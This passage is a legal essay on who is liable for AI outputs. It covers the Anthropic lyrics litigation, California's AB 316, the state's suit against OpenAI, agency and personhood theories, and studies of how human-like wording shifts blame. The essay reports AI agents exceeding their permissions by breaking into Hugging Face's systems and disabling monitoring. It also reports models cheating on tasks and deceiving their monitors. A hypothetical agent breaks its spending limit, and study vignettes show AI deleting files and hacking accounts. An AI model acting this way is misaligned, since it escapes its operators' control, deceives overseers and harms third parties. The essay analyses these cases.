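Anthropic also argues that its users are the ones who act. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO accuse the company of infringing the lyrics to 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They object to training Claude on the lyrics and to the lyrics in Claude's answers. Anthropic defends the training as fair use. For the answers, it says the direct infringer is the person who prompts Claude, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It adds that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the answers in evidence, and that it has long had safeguards against reproducing lyrics.

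In American copyright law, the direct infringer is whoever makes the copy. A company that helps others infringe, or profits from infringement it could have stopped, may also be liable under separate rules. Anthropic says the publishers dropped their claims under those rules the night before it filed its brief. If so, a finding that users make the copies could end this part of the case.

Anthropic's argument has support in the *Cablevision* case of 2008. A cable company let customers record television programmes on machines at its premises, and the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The court distinguished between asking a human employee to make a copy and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. For example, a shop makes the copy if its clerk photocopies a customer's book, but not if the customer uses a self-service photocopier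 there.

Comparing Claude to a person would hurt Anthropic here, because if Claude is like the clerk, the company makes the copy. In *Bartz*, Anthropic benefited from a comparison of its models to a reader who aspires to write. Anthropic can favor the comparison to a reader in one case and to a photocopier in the other without contradicting itself, since the first concerned the purpose of training and the second concerns who causes an output. But its ability to favor both shows how little either comparison has to do with what Claude is like.

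The photocopier comparison also has a weakness, because a photocopier's customer supplies the book. Justice Scalia made a similar point in a 2014 dissent about a television streaming service. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their customers, as photocopiers do, but differ because "they choose the content". Anthropic says it did not select these lyrics, which came in with a great deal of other text from the web. Still, a user who types a song's title supplies only a few words and gets back the lyrics, and the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics produced by such simple requests.

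Some users never asked for an existing song. In their original complaint, the publishers described a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, which Claude answered with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". It would be odd to call that user the infringer, because she wanted something new and may not have recognised the lyrics. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when a user works hard to get around the safeguards.

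Judge Eumi Lee, who also has the *Otter* case, held two hearings in October 2026. At the first, she appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At the second, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. These categories matter to who acted as well as to fair use, because a user who requests a verbatim copy plays a very different part from one who receives it by accident. The publishers argue that the lyrics in Claude's answers show why Anthropic copied them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

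No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December. In November a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but those claims concerned more than 20,000 songs and appear to belong to a separate suit. The publishers may file amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

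### Blaming the machine

Perplexity and Anthropic both point to their users. A company could also try to blame the AI system, but California's Assembly Bill 316 has prohibited this defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Connecticut has a narrower rule, which since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills.

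Under AB 316, a company can no longer argue that its program made its own decision. The plaintiff must still prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires, and the defendant may still bring evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the blame. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what the program would do, though in practice this may rest on much the same evidence as the barred argument. The law matters most where a company would have used the program's independence to deny any connection with the harm, as the Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be doing.

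California is now testing how far a company must answer for AI agents that act against its wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main theories:

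- Public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.
- Deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security misled the public and its users.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He accuses the company of building agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

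The complaint describes the models much as an employer might describe a dishonest employee, alleging that they "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive those who monitor them. But Bonta has to prove what OpenAI knew, what it did in response and what it promised, and neither theory depends on whether a model can be dishonest. When a California appeals court held paint companies liable in 2017 for the public nuisance of lead paint in homes, it likewise required proof that they had promoted the paint while knowing of the danger.

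A hacking claim under the CFAA would face a different problem, because the statute requires someone to access a computer intentionally. If an AI agent is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon*, someone at OpenAI would have to have intended the access, and presumably nobody there wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Treating the agents as tools therefore helps an AI company against a CFAA claim, but a claim based on missing safeguards does not require anyone to have intended the break-in.

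OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act in ways that do not match the company's instructions or goals. Pointing out that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI show that it took as much care as its competitors, but it helps less against the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

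The mismatch with OpenAI's instructions would matter more if the agents were employees, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm a worker causes while pursuing personal business. AB 316 is meant to bar the equivalent argument about software, though a court may have to decide how a law about harm "to the plaintiff" applies when the plaintiff is the state. Bonta also cites OpenAI's more recent reports that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. These autumn reports are relevant to whether a judge should order changes now, though they cannot show what OpenAI knew in July.

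### A $50,000 order

A simpler dispute shows how each comparison would affect the parties. A furniture workshop uses an AI agent to buy supplies and limits it to $5,000 an order. The agent orders $60,000 worth of walnut from a timber merchant who doesn't know about the limit. The merchant cuts the wood to size and delivers it. Nobody else wants those sizes, so the wood is now worth $10,000, and someone has to bear the $50,000 loss.

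If the agent is a tool, the workshop has in effect placed the order itself. It pays the merchant $60,000, sells the wood for $10,000 and loses $50,000. It might avoid the contract if the merchant knew or should have known that the order was a mistake, which is roughly what Quoine tried to prove about the cryptocurrency trades. It might also recover the loss from the company that sold it the agent, but software contracts usually limit the seller's liability, and American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses.

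If an employee had placed the order, the question would be whether she had authority to do so. The $5,000 limit means that she had no actual authority. The merchant could still hold the workshop to the order by showing apparent authority, which means that the workshop's own conduct led the merchant to reasonably believe she had permission. For example, the workshop might have paid for her large orders before. Without such conduct, there is no contract, and the merchant is left with the wood. A human employee might then owe the merchant compensation for claiming authority she did not have, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with. In this example, the comparison with a person may therefore favour the user over the merchant.

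Hiring an independent contractor shifts responsibility to the contractor for many accidents, but a contractor who buys things for a client is still the client's legal agent, so the merchant's claim against the workshop would again depend on authority. The difference is that the party that exceeded its instructions is now a business with money, and whichever of the merchant and the workshop ends up with the wood can usually claim the $50,000 from it. This works if the contractor is the vendor, but if the program itself is supposed to be the contractor, there is again nobody who can pay.

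Finally, the agent might be a legal person that bought the wood for itself. It would owe the full price, and the merchant would lose $50,000 unless the agent had assets or insurance.

| The AI agent is like | Who probably bears the $50,000 | Does current US law support the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | the workshop, unless the merchant should have noticed the mistake or the vendor broke a promise | Yes |
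| an employee | the workshop if there was apparent authority, otherwise the merchant | No, though a judge might borrow the rules on authority |
| an independent contractor | the vendor, if the vendor is the contractor | Not for the program, but possible for the vendor |
| a legal person buying for itself | the merchant, if the agent has no money | No |

A court will most likely treat the system as a tool and hold its user responsible, because the commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person using it. This is not certain, since the E-SIGN Act leaves "legally attributable" undefined and a workshop could argue that an order twelve times over its limit was not its own. *Mobley* gives some support to treating a vendor as an agent, but Lin was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes, and a vendor's contract will probably deny that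 the vendor is anyone's agent.

Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines such use as use by "a person other than the cardholder" who had no authority, and an AI agent is not a person. Read literally, the rule would protect the workshop if a thief ordered the walnut with its card, but not if an AI agent did the same. A judge could avoid this odd result by treating the vendor as the person who used the card, though the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon* supports treating the user as that person.

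### Proposals to make AI systems legal persons, and laws against it

A legal person does not have to resemble a human being. The law treats companies as legal persons mainly so that they can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Lawrence Solum used this fact in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which asks whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. He answered the objection that a program could not compensate anyone for its mistakes by arguing that it could carry insurance.

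In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems should not have legal personality. One common objection, which Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made in 2017, is that people and companies could use such a status to avoid liability for what their machines do.

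Insurance would answer the objection, but it would also remove much of the reason for the new status. Suppose a vendor has a million customers, and one in 10,000 suffers a $50,000 loss like the workshop's each year. Those 100 losses total $5 million a year, or $5 per customer. A legislature could make each AI agent a legal person with its own policy, or it could require the vendor to buy one policy for all of them. The second rule would get the merchant the same payment without creating a new kind of legal person.

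Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, because a system with something to gain from trading with people would have less reason to fight them. Their argument does not depend on compensating victims, so the availability of cheap insurance does not count against it. It does assume that AI systems have lasting goals of their own, but deciding who pays for harm an AI system causes does not require that assumption.

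Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, as did North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood. These laws mostly confirm what courts already hold. They would stop a judge from holding the program itself liable, but they do not help her decide whether the user or the vendor is liable.

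Bans on AI personhood may also be easier to get around than they look. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that existing company law already lets a program act through a legal person. A founder sets up a limited liability company, writes into its founding agreement that the company must do whatever the program decides, and then withdraws as its last member. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has no members. If the arrangement worked, the company would be the legal person, so a ban on AI personhood might not apply. A timber merchant who sold to the company could collect only what the founder had left in its bank account.

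## Do human comparisons change how judges and jurors decide?

Jurors can still blame an AI program even if a law against AI personhood keeps it from being a defendant. Critics of human comparisons worry that the wording alone can sway judges and jurors. Smit thinks Judge Alsup mistook a metaphor for a fact, and he argues that such metaphors influence judges' decisions, partly without the judges noticing. He draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them.

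Smit's evidence is a close reading of court opinions. It shows that the comparison with human learners was part of Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, but not that it caused the result, because a judge may choose a comparison after deciding the case. Two days later, Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison and still found the training in his case transformative and fair. This suggests that Alsup could have ruled for Anthropic without it, though the two rulings rested on different evidence. To find out whether a word changes decisions, researchers have to give people texts that differ only in that word and randomly assign who reads which.

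### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns crime rather than AI. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were identical. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" group. Only 3 per cent of the students identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer, while most cited the figures.

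If judges are like these students, their opinions are an unreliable guide to whether a comparison affected the decision. A judge may quote a comparison that made no difference or may be influenced by one that the opinion never mentions.

But the effect has proved hard to reproduce. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments based on a later version of the study, in which people chose from a list of five policies. The researchers added a neutral text that called crime a "problem". The metaphor made no detectable difference, even in the largest experiment, which had 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the text called it.

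Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. People rated it as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it, they found a small effect in the data from Steen's largest experiment. Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is weak evidence, even with a survey to justify it. Their new experiment, which offered only two policies, is more convincing. In the "beast" group, 61 per cent chose police patrols over education, compared with 53 per cent in the "virus" group. The gap was about 8 percentage points, down from 18 in the original study.

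Two reviews of experiments help explain when such effects are larger. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) found that metaphors developed as whole concepts shifted political opinions more than metaphorical words did. By analogy, OpenAI's extended comparison of a model to a student taking practice exams might persuade more than the word "learns" alone. *Real, but Limited* (2020), which combined 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes, but small ones in more realistic studies where people met competing descriptions. Judges and jurors normally hear competing comparisons too, because it is the opposing lawyers' job to offer a different one.

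### Does human wording shift responsibility?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Such wording could have this effect at a trial only if it led jurors to blame the system and, as a result, to blame the company less.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes whom people hold responsible for harm. They analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read one of two versions of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user,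 the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Across both technologies, the results favoured the conclusion that human wording made no meaningful difference to how responsible people thought any of the three were.

This is the most relevant evidence on wording, but it is weaker on responsibility than on some other opinions the researchers measured. To check that reading could change minds, they gave a separate group alarming articles about AI's dangers. Those readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but their rankings of how responsible users and developers were hardly changed. Rankings are also a crude measure, because a juror could shift 10 per cent of the fault from a company to its software and still rank the company first. For language models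 alone, the results on the responsibility of the user and of the system were inconclusive.

### Cars with names

Giving a product human features may have different effects from describing it in human words. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and the rest had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. Another vehicle then pulled out and hit them. People blamed the self-driving car less when it had the name and voice, by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

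The experiment does not show that a human name moves blame from the company to the car, because its blame score combined the responsibility of the car, its designers and its maker with the punishment they deserved. The crash was also plainly the other driver's fault. Waytz and colleagues had predicted the result, reasoning that people would trust Iris more and would excuse a competent driver whom somebody else had hit, which is a very different situation from a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice.

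Other studies disagree on whether people judge a machine more or less harshly when it seems human. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, 755 participants judged a self-driving car's choices in unavoidable fatal accidents less harshly when the researchers called it "Alina" and described it as having a mind. But *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an earlier study in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, also found that seeing a mind in an AI system made people blame it more. Joo had expected people to blame the humans involved less as a result, but reports a firm finding only about the AI system.

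The participants were making moral judgments, not applying a rule of liability. Some of the studies also left out the company that developed the AI. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, and the system hacked bank accounts. They blamed the system more than the user, but the story included no developer for them to blame instead.

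### What mock jurors did with the system's share

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) resembled a trial much more closely. The researchers taught 199 Americans a simplified version of negligence law and gave each two cases about accidental harm involving generative AI. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

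About 36 per cent of participants at first assigned some fault to the system. In a case about lost data, one participant assigned it 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. Each then reassigned the system's 15 per cent in a different way. The last two columns apply their answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming that the victim's share reduces the award and that each defendant pays only its own share.

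| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant A added the system's entire share to the company's. Participant B divided it among the company, the user and the victim, roughly in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C increased the victim's and user's combined share by more than the system's share, which reduced the company's share below its starting level.

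In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the system, the victim or the user took on at least part of that blame. This figure includes people like B, who may only have been making the numbers add up to 100. On a stricter measure, which counts only shifts beyond B's kind of rescaling, removing the system from the list helped the company at someone else's expense in 27 per cent of these answers.

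The study does not show that human comparisons lead people to blame software, because everyone read the same descriptions. Participants who saw more human qualities in the AI systems they used were at most slightly more likely to blame the system (the correlations were about 0.1 and could have been zero). People may blame software simply because it did the deleting. The participants also worked alone and online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

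Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either. This would help if blame shifted to a user with no money. C's victim could collect $75,000 from the company alone, but she would still lose $25,000 for her own share of the fault.

None of these experiments used judges or real legal decisions, and only the last used mock jurors. Its results matter most for injury cases that reach a jury. They are weak evidence about fair use cases, which judges have mostly decided on written arguments and with an appeal likely. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the word "learns" won *Bartz* for Anthropic, or the claim that judges are unaffected by such words.

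### What OpenAI has told different courts

Lawyers also notice when a company likens its model to a person in one lawsuit and describes it as a tool in another. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI's lawyers compared a model in training to a student. In *Walters*, the Georgia defamation case, they said that a journalist had misused a "software tool". When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, the company said that he had broken its terms of use.

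These descriptions can all be true, even though they sound inconsistent. A spam filter learns from the messages people mark as junk, and it is still a tool. In the New York case, the comparison to a student helps explain why OpenAI copied books, whereas the Georgia dispute was about who was at fault for a false sentence. OpenAI would contradict itself only if two of its arguments relied on facts that could not both be true.

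An AI company could take conflicting positions on who determines a chatbot's answers. In the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that the user who prompts Claude makes the copy, and that the company did not select the lyrics. Suppose an injured user sued Anthropic, and it responded that Claude's sentences were its own editorial choices, protected by the First Amendment. That would conflict with its argument in the lyrics case. Anthropic might reply that it shapes Claude's general manner while users bring about particular answers, but a judge could fairly ask which of these explains the sentence that did the harm. Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which does not require the company to be the speaker.

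A company could also contradict itself about what its engineers can do. OpenAI told a person who complained about a wrong date of birth that it could block the answer but not correct it. That is consistent with its reliance on filters in the copyright litigation, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise to a judge that OpenAI could remove one novel from a finished model and leave everything else intact.

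### Why judicial estoppel rarely helps

American courts can use judicial estoppel to stop a party from reversing its position. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), New Hampshire claimed a river up to the Maine shore, although it had agreed in an earlier case that the border ran down the middle. The Supreme Court held New Hampshire to the earlier position. It considered whether the two positions were clearly inconsistent, whether the first court had accepted the earlier one, and whether the change would give the state an unfair advantage.

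The authors suing OpenAI would struggle to use this doctrine. "Tool" and "student" are not clearly inconsistent, and the Georgia judge did not rely on ChatGPT being a tool when ruling for OpenAI. The motion in which OpenAI complained of misuse failed, and the company later won on other grounds. The doctrine would not work well in the other direction either, since the New York judge had not yet ruled on the motion containing the student comparison. Many AI cases also settle before a judge accepts either side's description.

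*Bartz* is a more promising case for estoppel because Judge Alsup accepted a comparison with human readers, and Anthropic benefited from it. But that comparison does not conflict with Anthropic's argument in the lyrics case.

An opponent usually does better to use a company's statements as evidence. American courts generally allow this, and it does not require an earlier victory. ConverseNow's advertising about its "self-learning system" hurt the company in the wiretap case because it revealed how the company used calls. A more mechanical description of the same practice would have been just as damaging.

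### Advice on wording

Judges have some general guidance on AI, but little on how to handle a lawyer's comparison of AI to people. The judiciary of England and Wales has published guidance since 2023 that explains chatbot output as a prediction of likely words, but it mainly covers judges' own use of AI. Scholars have addressed the vocabulary more directly. The GenLaw report, for example, warns that "learning" and "memorisation" are technical terms.

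Some writers would replace human terms for AI altogether. In World Intellectual Property Review's *Anthropomorphizing AI*, Roanie Levy, an adviser to the copyright licensing organisation CCC, recommends saying that a model "processes data" instead of "learns". But Levy also describes language models as "learning statistical relationships", which shows how hard the word is to avoid. The substitute is also too vague for a copyright case, because it covers both a program that counts the words in a novel and one that stores the whole text.

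Levy also writes that works remain embedded in a model after training, which is true of some books and some models but not all. This claim favours copyright owners, so using it to replace a word that favours AI companies does not make the description neutral.

A judge can test a human comparison by rewriting the sentence without it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In *ROSS*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that software analyses data to "learn" a task. Her ruling would be the same if she had written that engineers adjust the software until it performs the task. Judge Alsup's conclusion, however, no longer follows if the schoolchildren are removed from his sentence. What remains is that a company copied books to build a product whose output may compete with them, and he would still have to explain why that competition does not count.
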